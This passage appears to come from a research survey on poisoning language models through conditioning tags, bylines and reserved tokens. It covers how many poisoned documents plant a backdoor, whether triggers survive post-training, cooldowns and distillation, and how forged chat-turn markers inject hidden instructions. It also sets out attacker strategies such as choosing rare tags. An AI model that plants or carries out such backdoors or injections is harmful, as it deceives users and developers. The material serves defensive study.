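Jia and Wu also varied the annotation's reliability, the fraction of training questions in which it marked the correct option. In the other questions it marked a random wrong option, but the target answer was still correct. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models followed misleading annotations much more often as reliability approached 1.0. In fitted curves, this increase began at a reliability of about 0.88 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen3 and 0.94 for Gemma. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3 followed misleading annotations 5% of the time after training at a reliability of 0.5, and 95% of the time after training at 1.0.

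One possible reason for the late onset is that the models could already solve most of the mathematics problems without annotations. After training at a reliability of 0.5, they solved 81% to 87% of them this way, so relying on the annotation instead would improve accuracy if it were right 90% of the time but reduce accuracy if it were right only 70% of the time. Jia and Wu suggest instead that training may favour the annotation because following it is a simpler rule than solving the problem. They did not measure the complexity of either rule, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

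This reliability measures how often a label points to the right answer, while the answer that training rewards stays the same. It differs from the malicious share, which is how often the rewarded text is itself malicious. An ideal conditional model with a malicious share of 50% would produce malicious text half the time, with no threshold to cross, so the steep rise near 0.9 does not mean that an attacker must write 90% of the documents under a tag.

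#### Rare annotations and instructions to ignore them

Another part of the study varied how many training questions carried an annotation, while keeping every annotation accurate. This comes closer to testing how rare a tag can be and still affect the output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the annotation marked a wrong option in testing, so a lower score means the model relied more on the annotation.

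| Share of training questions with an annotation | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 81.5 | 47.8 | 22.6 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 | 66.8 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 17.2 | 10.4 |

At the 1% setting, only 61 of the 6,000 training questions were annotated. When the test questions had no annotations, Gemma still scored about 81% and Qwen3 about 88% at every setting from 1% to 10%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 0% models were tested on a different number of questions, so the size of the drop from 0% to 1% is uncertain. The decline from 1% to 10% is stronger evidence. Because the total number of training questions stayed fixed, the experiment cannot show whether the number of annotated examples or their share matters more.

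Some of this dependence may have existed before the fine-tuning. Jia and Wu trained another Qwen3 model only on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses with no reward annotations, and it followed a misleading "(Reward: 5)" on 59.7% of questions. Ordinary CommonsenseQA training may suppress this tendency, and annotated training may partly restore it. The results for neutral words are better evidence that a model can learn a new dependence, because in a separate test, Qwen3 and Gemma models trained without annotations followed "Temperature" and several other words on only 2% to 9% of questions.

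Telling the models to ignore the annotation hardly helped. Qwen3 still followed the misleading annotation on 97% of questions, and Gemma followed it on all of them. The instruction corrected only five of Qwen3's 300 answers. Under the same instruction, models trained without annotations answered 78% and 86% of the questions correctly. Adding the instruction to every training example did not help either, but the annotations in that training were always right, so the models could answer correctly without learning to obey it. The prompt test used a single wording, and a better one might do more. Even so, developers should not rely on a system prompt instruction to counter a poisoned tag.

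A competing label weakened the reward annotation's effect much more. When the correct option was labeled "(Correct answer)" and a wrong one had the reward annotation, Qwen3 chose the wrong one only 13.8% of the time, and Llama chose the option labeled correct 96.9% of the time. A tag that almost completely controls the output in one prompt can have little control in another that includes a different cue.

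Jia and Wu ran one exploratory test with free text, which is closer to writing a malicious document than choosing a letter is, though still far from it. They trained models on ordinary responses under a system prompt offering a reward for completing the request appropriately, then changed the prompt to offer the reward for politely declining a harmless question. Qwen3 and Gemma declined every time, even when the reward was in invented units called "florps". Llama declined 79% of the time with "florps" and 100% of the time with "reward". Models trained without the offer of a reward never declined. However, the test prompt described the desired behaviour, whereas a conditioning tag would have to trigger its payload without describing it.

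The study supports the premise that models can pick out and use an arbitrary tag, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining. Its main experiments fine-tuned small sets of extra weights on at most 8,000 questions, placed the annotation beside the answer options and involved no attacker. None of the training answers were harmful, and a check for wider misalignment in the annotated models flagged no responses.

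### What happens without the tag

A poisoned tag is hard to find if the payload stays away when nobody enters the tag. The model then has to infer the source from the text. Castillo and colleagues write its prediction as a weighted average over the possible sources:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) · p(c | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each source counts in proportion to its probability given the text so far. A poisoned tag therefore raises the false activation rate by roughly the probability the model assigns to that tag multiplied by the payload rate under it. In the byline example, 270 of the 50,250 documents on the subject (0.54%) carry the author's name. Multiplying this by the 93% payload rate gives the same 0.5% as before.

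Training with tags can weaken a model's ability to infer the same information from the text alone. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested this on artificial sentences. The researchers generated each sentence in five steps and chose one of two sets of rules at each step, which gives 32 possible grammars. The metadata recorded some or all of these choices. Half the training sentences included the metadata, and the other half had blank markers in its place. Test prompts contained only the blank markers and the first few symbols of a sentence, and the model had to complete the sentence grammatically.

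| Choices recorded in the metadata | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

With a prompt of five symbols, models trained with detailed metadata almost always failed, while those trained without metadata succeeded about four times in five. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from each model's internal state. For the models with three or five recorded choices, the classifiers did no better than chance on the shortest prompts. With longer prompts the gap mostly disappeared, and some of the models trained with metadata did better than the one without. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues saw gains without tags in tests whose prompts included worked examples.

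If web text behaves the same way, a poisoned tag could be harder to notice than calculations for an ideal model suggest. Suppose the byline appears on 10,250 of a corpus's 100 million documents. A model that cannot infer the source from a short prompt would assign the byline a probability equal to its overall frequency, about 0.01%. The payload would then appear in roughly one answer in 10,000, compared with one in 200 for an ideal model. This estimate extrapolates from artificial grammars, and a cooldown on untagged documents might restore much of the model's ability to infer the source.

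A developer who compares the models' average loss on text without tags could conclude that the tags had changed nothing. When the test sentences had no metadata, all the models had almost the same loss, even at the fifth position, where their completions differed sharply. Adding the metadata substantially lowered the loss of the models trained with it.

Longer prompts give the model more evidence about the source, and anyone can write them. Castillo and colleagues point out that a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make an ordinary model write like Reddit. Similarly, an attacker who cannot enter a poisoned tag might imitate the documents that carried it. When a tag is ordinary text at the top of a prompt, text below it that points to another source should also be able to weaken the tag's effect.

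Castillo and colleagues designed their model to prevent this kind of interference. The model receives the description through a channel that the text cannot alter, and they spliced the training documents to make the preceding text a less useful guide to what follows. The resulting control withstood adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering in comparable models. This is an advantage when the developer chooses the signal, but if an attacker managed to poison a signal in such a channel, the rest of the prompt would probably do little to override it.

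### Harm that does not need the user to enter the tag

A tag can also affect how much a model learns from the documents that carry it. This can cause harm in a second way, because the model can repeat false claims it learned under a trusted tag to people who never enter that tag.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated the effect with random tags. They fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases. Separate documents defined the aliases, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random six-character strings. Definitions that began with the first string, the reliable tag, always agreed with the questions and answers, while those that began with the second,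 the unreliable tag, never did.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers to show which were true. A third of these definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag and a third a new tag. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one, even though the questions contained no tag. The training loss was essentially the same under these two tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well but made more use of the ones tagged as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later documents.

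The effect grew as each tag was paired more consistently with true or false definitions. When half the definitions under each tag were true, the tags had no effect. When 95% were true under the reliable tag and 95% were false under the unreliable one, the model made more use of false definitions under the reliable tag than of true ones under the unreliable tag. This happened even though its training included questions and answers that contradicted the false definitions.

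An established byline with 10,000 genuine documents and 250 malicious ones is a poor trigger for malicious text in general, because only 2.4% of its documents are malicious. But the genuine documents give the byline a record of reliability, which could lead the model to learn the attacker's claims more readily. A tag with many genuine documents may therefore suit an attacker who wants the model to learn a false claim as fact, but an attacker who wants a trigger needs a tag with few genuine documents on the chosen subject.

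The false claim would appear whether or not the prompt contained the byline, so the result would not be a backdoor in the usual sense. The attack success rate and the false activation rate could be equal. Blocking the byline in users' prompts would not prevent the claim. But a tester could find it with an ordinary question, if they thought to ask about that subject.

How a tag changes later learning is still unclear. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that definitions under the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction closer to that of the matching questions and answers. Learning such a definition would then also improve the answers. They also trained a classifier to identify, from the model's internal state, which tag had accompanied an alias's definition, but it failed with the word order used in the main experiment.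 This suggests that the tag has its effect during training and that the model does not use a record of the tag when it answers.

The evidence for this route comes from artificial definitions, which are far removed from real pretraining, and the effect was small. It became noticeable in Pythia models at about 1 billion parameters and grew with size, so it would be a greater concern in larger models. It weakened when the researchers used larger training batches, but the models' general performance also fell. The effect also depended on word order and disappeared in most tests when the person's name did not come last in the definition.

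One result also makes it hard to predict how a model would treat an unfamiliar source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions under the new tag than on those under the reliable one, which they could not explain. The reliable tag still did better than the unreliable one in the same test, and the effect also appeared when they trained on all the documents together. But a model may not discount a tag with no record, so an attacker might not need to borrow a trusted name.

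## How many poisoned documents are needed and what later training removes

Experiments on pretraining suggest that a model can learn a backdoor from a few hundred documents that an attacker publishes, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It is less certain that the backdoor lasts through later training, which matters for conditioned models because their final stages of training often leave out the tags.

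### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Early work measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. For the simplest payload, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger, the researchers reduced the share by a factor of ten at a time, and the backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

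Because every model saw the same amount of data, this experiment could not show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned tokens or their absolute number. If the share matters, an attacker who needs to poison 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would need 100 million tokens, a hundred times as many as were enough in the experiment.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget well, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and three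 random seeds for each combination gave 72 models. A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a short made-up string as the trigger, and several hundred random tokens.

To test for the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A value of 100 means, roughly, that the model gave the average token a probability of 1%. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

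The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect was about the same. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had seen far more clean text by then. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

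Souly and colleagues also tested a second payload, which left the text fluent. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a copy saved halfway through its original run, and trained it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

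The threshold of 250 depends on the training setup. In another Pythia test, the researchers used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and the model needed about four batches, or 4,100 examples, to reach a high success rate. Concentrated poison is less efficient, perhaps because the model needs many separate updates to link the trigger to the behavior. The number needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

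### Does the count carry over to a tag?

Conditional probability makes the near-constant count less surprising. No clean document in these experiments contained the trigger, so adding clean text made the trigger rarer but left p(payload | trigger) in the data at 100%. An ideal conditional model would produce the payload after the trigger however much other text it had seen. The experiments suggest real models come close to this after 250 examples of a simple payload, but not after 100.

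An unused tag is in the same position, because the attacker wrote every document under it. A familiar byline is different, because a larger crawl will probably find more of the author's genuine work. In the earlier example of a byline with 250 malicious and 20 genuine documents on one subject, a crawl ten times larger might find 200 genuine ones, and the malicious share would fall from 93% to 56%. An attacker who wants to control a familiar byline therefore has to publish enough documents for the model to learn the link and also outnumber the genuine ones on the subject. The figure of 250 is evidence only about how many documents the model needs to learn the link.

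Even for an unused tag, the number could be higher or lower:

- In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the payload came immediately after the trigger. A conditioning tag stands at the start of a document, and the malicious passage may come hundreds of tokens later, which could make the link harder to learn.
- A conditioned model has already learned from millions of other documents that the tag predicts the text. It might therefore need fewer examples to learn what one more tag means.
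- Gibberish is an easy payload. Plausible but dangerous advice asks more of the model, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

The models in that study were also small, and trained on little data by current standards. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested triggers at a more realistic scale. Gaperon is an openly released set of French and English models from the French research institute Inria, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The researchers planted two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. One three-word Latin trigger switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. The models saw 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, once each. The researchers then tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents.

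| Model size | French trigger success | German trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The models learned the triggers despite training on trillions of clean tokens. But each trigger had about a hundred times as many examples as the 250 in the gibberish experiment, so Gaperon can't show whether a few hundred would be enough at this scale.

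The payload also used an ability the models already had. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), the Gaperon triggers take over the models' existing language components instead of creating a separate hidden circuit. If other backdoors work this way, an attacker only has to teach the model when to use a skill that it can learn from the rest of its training data. This would be enough for many malicious payloads, since a model that can write medical advice or computer code can also write bad versions of both. It might not be enough for payloads that need knowledge or fluency the model lacks. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cautions that triggers for harmful text may work differently from those that switch languages.

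### Which payloads survive post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference tuning, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned models through both, using one dataset of helpful conversations and another of safe answers. They tested three payloads besides gibberish, each at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

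| Payload | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the private text in the prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| False claims and biased product comparisons | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

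The poisoned documents imitated conversations in the formats of five other chatbots. The finished models used a different format, but three of the four payloads still had an effect. This is weak evidence that an attacker could plant a tag at the top of web pages and have it work in a chat, where the surrounding text looks different.

Post-training contradicted the attack for harmful requests with safe answers, but it also contradicted the gibberish attack with every sensible answer. The gibberish attack survived, so contradiction alone does not explain why the other failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write coherent answers to harmful requests. With the trigger present, the output often became incoherent instead of harmful, so post-training had not completely removed the trigger's effect.

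The false claims had no trigger, so they resemble the false statements that a model might learn under a trusted byline and repeat to everyone, which is a separate risk of using tags. Post-training did not correct the false claims, probably because none of its examples dealt with them.

The best-known earlier study of this question is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which used models from Anthropic's Claude family. Its payloads included flawed code and a hostile stock phrase. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, not through documents in the pretraining data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reported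 backdoors from pretraining that survived clean post-training in command-line agents.

Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with their German payload. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for training a model to answer harmful requests safely, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples lowered the rate to below 30%.

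These examples are not known to have contained the trigger. They taught the model to avoid German even when the question gave it a reason to use German, and this seems to have carried over to prompts with the trigger. Post-training can therefore weaken a backdoor without using its trigger, if it trains directly against the payload. Refusal training might do the same for a poisoned tag that produces openly harmful instructions. It would be less likely to help against subtly wrong advice, because developers don't write training examples against errors they don't know about.

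### Why a cooldown may leave the backdoor in place

A cooldown opposes the backdoor even less directly. Its loss depends only on p(x) for untagged documents, not on p(payload | c), the probability of the payload given a poisoned tag c. A model can therefore reach a low loss in the cooldown whether or not it still produces malicious text under the tag. The same applies to post-training on prompts without tags. Neither stage includes examples of the tag followed by benign text, which would directly contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

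This argument is an inference, not an experimental result, and the backdoor might not survive. The model uses the same weights with and without a tag, so updates that improve its untagged predictions can disturb what it has learned about the tag.

The closest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues' experiment with a language-switching backdoor. After the attack success rate reached almost 100%, they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate declined slowly, even though the clean text contained no direct counterexamples. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training, but with no clear pattern.

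In a related run that started near the end of Pythia's original training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each additional step of clean training would add less protection than the one before. For example, going from 100 to 1,000 steps would remove about as many percentage points as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, some strings that resembled the trigger could switch the language. These false activations quickly became rare during clean training, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. If a cooldown acts the same way on a poisoned tag, testers who try similar tags would be less likely to find the payload.

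A cooldown could do more or less than this. The 1,700 steps covered about 3.6 billion tokens, while a cooldown over the last tenth of a 10-trillion-token training run would be almost 300 times longer. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so each step of a cooldown changes the weights less. The domain names in Gao and colleagues' experiments still steered their model after a cooldown of 16 billion tokens. Those names were attached to many more documents than an attacker is likely to publish, so a poisoned tag might lose its effect sooner.

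The argument also depends on where the tag comes from. A developer can leave out a reserved token or a URL field by not adding it. Bylines are often part of the page itself, so a cooldown that removes only the developer's tags will leave them in. The model may then see a familiar author's name above her genuine articles, which provide the counterexamples that the cooldown otherwise lacks. An invented byline appears only on the attacker's pages, so the cooldown has no counterexamples for it.

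If the documents are shuffled randomly and the cooldown is the last tenth of training, about 25 of an attacker's 250 documents will land in the cooldown. Their tags are removed there, so the model learns from them to produce the payload without the tag. They would probably have little effect on a common subject, but on a rare one they could raise the false activation rate and make the attack easier to notice.

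An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could train several conditioned models on the same data, with a few hundred harmless but recognisable documents under one unused tag. They would measure the attack success rate and false activation rate, then continue training in one of three ways:

1. on ordinary documents without tags;
2. on ordinary documents with their usual tags, but never the planted one; or
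3. on the same mixture with some benign documents under the planted tag.

If only the third method removed the backdoor, the other two probably failed because they lacked counterexamples. If all three removed it equally fast, ordinary forgetting would be enough to remove it, and the argument would have little practical importance. Testing cooldowns of different lengths would show whether the decline stays logarithmic. Repeating the experiment with refusal training would show how much removal depends on opposing the payload.

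### Whether a student model inherits the trigger

Developers often train a smaller model, called the student, to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. This process, called distillation, gives a backdoor another way to spread, even if the student's developer never uses the poisoned documents.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that triggered behaviour can pass from teacher to student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each prompt, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers first fine-tuned teachers to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a rare but ordinary word. They then distilled each teacher using about 10,000 prompts, a small fraction of which contained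 the trigger. They tested four teacher-student pairs, with students of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' attack success rates ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%, in a student that also complied with 15.8% of harmful requests without the trigger. Older distillation methods, which use fixed answers instead of the student's own, gave success rates of 53% to 62% for the same pair of models. Later fine-tuning on clean data reduced that student's rate only to 55%.

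Removing harmful answers from the student's output during training did not prevent the backdoor from transferring from the teacher. The backdoor passed through the teacher's probabilities, which differed between prompts with the trigger and matching prompts without it. When Fu and colleagues averaged out this difference, the gap between the student's attack success rate and its false activation rate almost disappeared.

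This suggests that a poisoned tag would transfer poorly if no distillation prompt contained it, because the teacher would rarely produce the behavior the tag triggers. A reserved token that users never type would be the clearest case. A byline might transfer better, since its individual words can appear in ordinary prompts. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested triggers made of several common words and found stronger transfer when more of the distillation prompts contained at least one of those words. However, the researchers had designed those backdoors to transfer this way, and a byline that an attacker has simply placed on malicious pages may not behave similarly.

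Conditioned models add a risk that these experiments did not cover. A developer may put a tag naming a trusted author or website at the top of each prompt to get better training text from a teacher model. If an attacker has poisoned that tag, the teacher will write the payload into the student's training data. If the developer then removes the tag before training the student, the student could learn to produce the payload without any trigger.

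## Reserved tokens as triggers

A reserved token should be the hardest tag for an outsider to poison, because ordinary text isn't supposed to produce it. This protection depends on the tokenizer and on how the developer decides which documents get the tag. If either fails, a reserved token could make a strong trigger.

### One vocabulary entry, one embedding

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very short units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs according to a fixed list of rules. A common word usually ends up as one token and a rare word as several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents it.

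Reserved tokens skip the merging step because the tokenizer first searches the text for their written forms and converts each match directly to a single ID. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, which documents a widely used software library, describes a list of special tokens that the tokenizer will not split.

Suppose a developer reserves the token `<bad>` for bad text. The tokenizer can turn those five characters into one reserved ID. If it treats them as ordinary text instead, it might produce the three tokens `<`, `bad` and `>`, all of which occur in millions of other documents. The two versions look identical on a screen but share no tokens.

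Trigger strings in backdoor research, such as "SUDO", are usually ordinary text. A tokenizer splits them into the same pieces it uses for other words, so experiments with them don't directly measure what a reserved token would do.

The way a tokenizer splits a string can change the model's answer. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", a single vocabulary entry. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space after "fort", which splits it into familiar tokens, the model correctly described an icon library. The researchers also removed the merge rules behind thousands of faulty tokens in two models, so that the same characters reached the model in smaller pieces. This alone fixed 37% of the faulty tokens in one model and 41% in the other, but it broke some normal tokens.

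A reserved token's embedding depends mainly on the documents that contain it. In models with separate input and output embeddings, the training signal for the input embedding e of token c is

∂L/∂e = Σ ∂L/∂hₜ, summed over the positions t where c appears

where L is the loss and hₜ is the vector that enters the model at position t. If c appears only in poisoned documents, they supply the entire signal. A byline made of common words has no embedding of its own, and every other document containing those words also changes their embeddings.

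While a reserved token is absent from the data during a cooldown, only weight decay changes its input embedding, by shrinking it slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, the embedding keeps about 74% of its length after 10,000 steps. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found that some developers apply weight decay to the embeddings of absent tokens, some only to those of tokens in the current batch, and some to no embeddings. In the last two cases, a cooldown without tags would leave a poisoned token's embedding unchanged, though the trigger could still weaken because the rest of the model would change.

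### Who attaches the token to a document

If the pipeline never converts web text into reserved tokens, an attacker has to work through whatever assigns them:

- A classifier may score each document and choose the token. The attacker then has to write malicious text that gets the desired score. A classifier of offensive language, for example, may give a high score to polite but dangerous medical advice.
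- A metadata rule may assign the token according to a page's source, language or licence. The attacker then needs pages that satisfy the rule.
- An insider, or someone who has broken into the pipeline, can attach any token to any document, including a token that no other document carries.

The first two routes work best for rare tokens. Let q be the fraction of documents on a subject that carry a tag. By Bayes' rule,

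malicious share with the tag ≤ malicious share without it / q

with equality when every malicious document carries the tag. Take the earlier example of 250 malicious and 50,000 genuine documents on one subject, a malicious share of 0.5%. If a "high quality" token covers half the documents, it can at most double this share, to 1%. A token that covers 1% of the documents could raise it to about 50%. A broad quality label is therefore a poor trigger for an outsider's payload, while a rarely used token could be a good one.

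A rare reserved token may also stay associated with malicious text for longer. If the only documents containing the token are 250 poisoned ones, the training data would need another 4,750 benign documents with the same token to reduce the poisoned share to 5%. A larger crawl can supply benign documents with a real author's byline, but those with a reserved token appear only if the developer's pipeline adds them, and a developer who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to add them.

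### When ordinary text becomes a reserved token

Some models have probably already been trained on reserved tokens by accident, through web text. Land and Bartolo often found signs of training in tokens that should never have appeared in the data, such as the mask token, which stands for a hidden word. They think the likely cause is that code and guides about language models contain these tokens' written forms, which some tokenizers convert into the tokens themselves. An attacker could publish such text on purpose. This wouldn't work on every model, since Jamba had 1,542 untrained special tokens and only one that showed signs of training.

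Tokenizers differ in how they handle text that matches a special token. The copy of OpenAI's tiktoken library hosted by GeneNetwork raises an error by default, and a comment in the code warns that such tokens can "trick a model into doing something we don't want". Code documented by PyTorch treats the match as ordinary text. *StruQ* (2024), a defence against malicious instructions in a model's input, deletes the written forms of its reserved tokens from untrusted text.

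These protections often fail in deployed models. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models. These models use reserved tokens to mark where each speaker's turn or a tool's output begins. All 256 tokenizers converted typed copies of at least one such marker into the real token. A commonly recommended setting is meant to prevent this, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still converted at least one marker with the setting on. The setting protects only tokens that the developer has registered as special, and many developers had not registered the markers for tool use and reasoning.

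The audit covers what users type, and developers may use safer settings when they prepare pretraining data. But if a pipeline has the same fault, anyone who publishes a web page can attach a reserved token to it, which makes the token no harder to poison than a byline.

Escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning, helps only if it covers the characters used in the markers. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that the standard escaping for web pages neutralised markers written with angle brackets but left those with square brackets intact. Escaping would offer little protection in a crawl, because software that extracts text from web pages normally turns escaped characters back into the originals.

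Conversion also affects who can use a finished backdoor. If a chat system converts typed text into reserved tokens, an attacker can plant a poisoned token in a web page that the model reads, just as they could plant a rare byline. Preventing the conversion may not be enough if similar-looking text has the same effect. To test this with turn markers, Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in text that five models had to process and measured how often the models obeyed it.

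| What came before the hidden instruction | Typed markers converted | Conversion prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled copies of the markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Exact markers for a new user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Exact markers for a tool result (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For user turns, the markers' appearance mattered much more than the reserved IDs. The IDs became more important when the system prompt told the model to treat the user's text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that warning reduced obedience to an unmarked instruction to 4.1%, but a forged user turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Preventing the markers from being converted to reserved IDs lowered that success rate to 50.0%.

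A conditioning tag should depend more on its ID than these markers do. Chat models may have been trained on many kinds of text that look like a change of speaker, whereas a private tag's written form may never appear in the training text. Nothing in training would then link the spelling to the reserved token. This is less certain for a tag with a descriptive name, because its words have meanings of their own.

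### Good and bad tokens

Korbak and colleagues provide the most detailed example of reserved tokens used for safety in pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, using separate models to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information, and follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. Those that scored at or above a threshold got the "good" token in front, and the others got the "bad" token. A random 1% got neither, which slightly improved the models' general ability.

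The models learned both embeddings from scratch along with all their other weights. In separate experiments, the researchers added the two tokens to models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. They set each new embedding to the average of the existing ones plus a little random noise, to keep it close to what the model had already learned. Performance still fell noticeably for the first 100 million tokens. An attacker's few hundred documents contain far fewer tokens than that, so a newly added token might need more poisoned data than the pretraining experiments suggest. But the drop may have come from the change of format across the whole dataset, not the difficulty of learning one token.

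Starting from the good token greatly reduced offensive text. Over 4,096 samples, the scorer's average probability that a text was toxic was 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the model with control tokens, which also scored slightly higher on a reading comprehension test. The score for personal information was 0.0013 when the researchers used the tokens throughout training and 0.0018 when they introduced them halfway through.

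The good token did not make the models safe against deliberate attacks. Another language model wrote prompts to provoke bad output and refined them over ten rounds. The models with control tokens resisted better than ordinary ones on offensive text and personal information, but their scores kept getting worse without levelling off.

#### Blocking the bad token

Because the loss in this method includes the control tokens, the models also learn to write them. A text that starts with the good token could therefore switch to the bad one partway through. If the chance of switching were 2% per sentence, about 18% of ten-sentence texts would contain a bad token. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the bad token's probability to zero during generation. For offensive text and personal information, they also blocked further good tokens. For code, they let the model write a good token before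 each line and removed these tokens afterwards.

Blocking the bad token prevents the model from generating it, but if a user can enter it in the prompt, the model will still condition on it. The main experiments always started from the good token, so they don't show how much offensive text the model would produce after the bad one.

A rough estimate is possible if the ordinary model's output is a weighted average of the output under the two tokens. If a fraction f of sentences carry the bad token and the text under it has toxicity x, then

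0.0141 ≈ (1 − f) · 0.0011 + f · x

If f is 10%, x is about 0.13, or 120 times the score under the good token. If f is 50%, x is about 0.027, or 25 times as high. The true figure could be quite different, because the tokens label sentences while the scores are for whole samples. But the more toxic text the good token excludes, the more must appear under the bad token.

Developers of large models have used such tokens too. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2, for which Google added toxicity control tokens to only part of the pretraining data and obtained good results.

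### Can a harm label bring out what it marks?

*Safety Pretraining* uses a single harm token, with no matching token for good text. To train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers inserted the token at random positions in unsafe passages, so that it made up 5% of the sequence length, and never put it in safe text. The text around the token is therefore harmful, except where the classifier made an error.

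The finished model uses the token as a warning signal. During generation, it keeps several candidate continuations and compares how likely the harm token is to follow each one. It discards the half where the harm token is most likely, then chooses the most likely text from the rest. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same token and a similar search.

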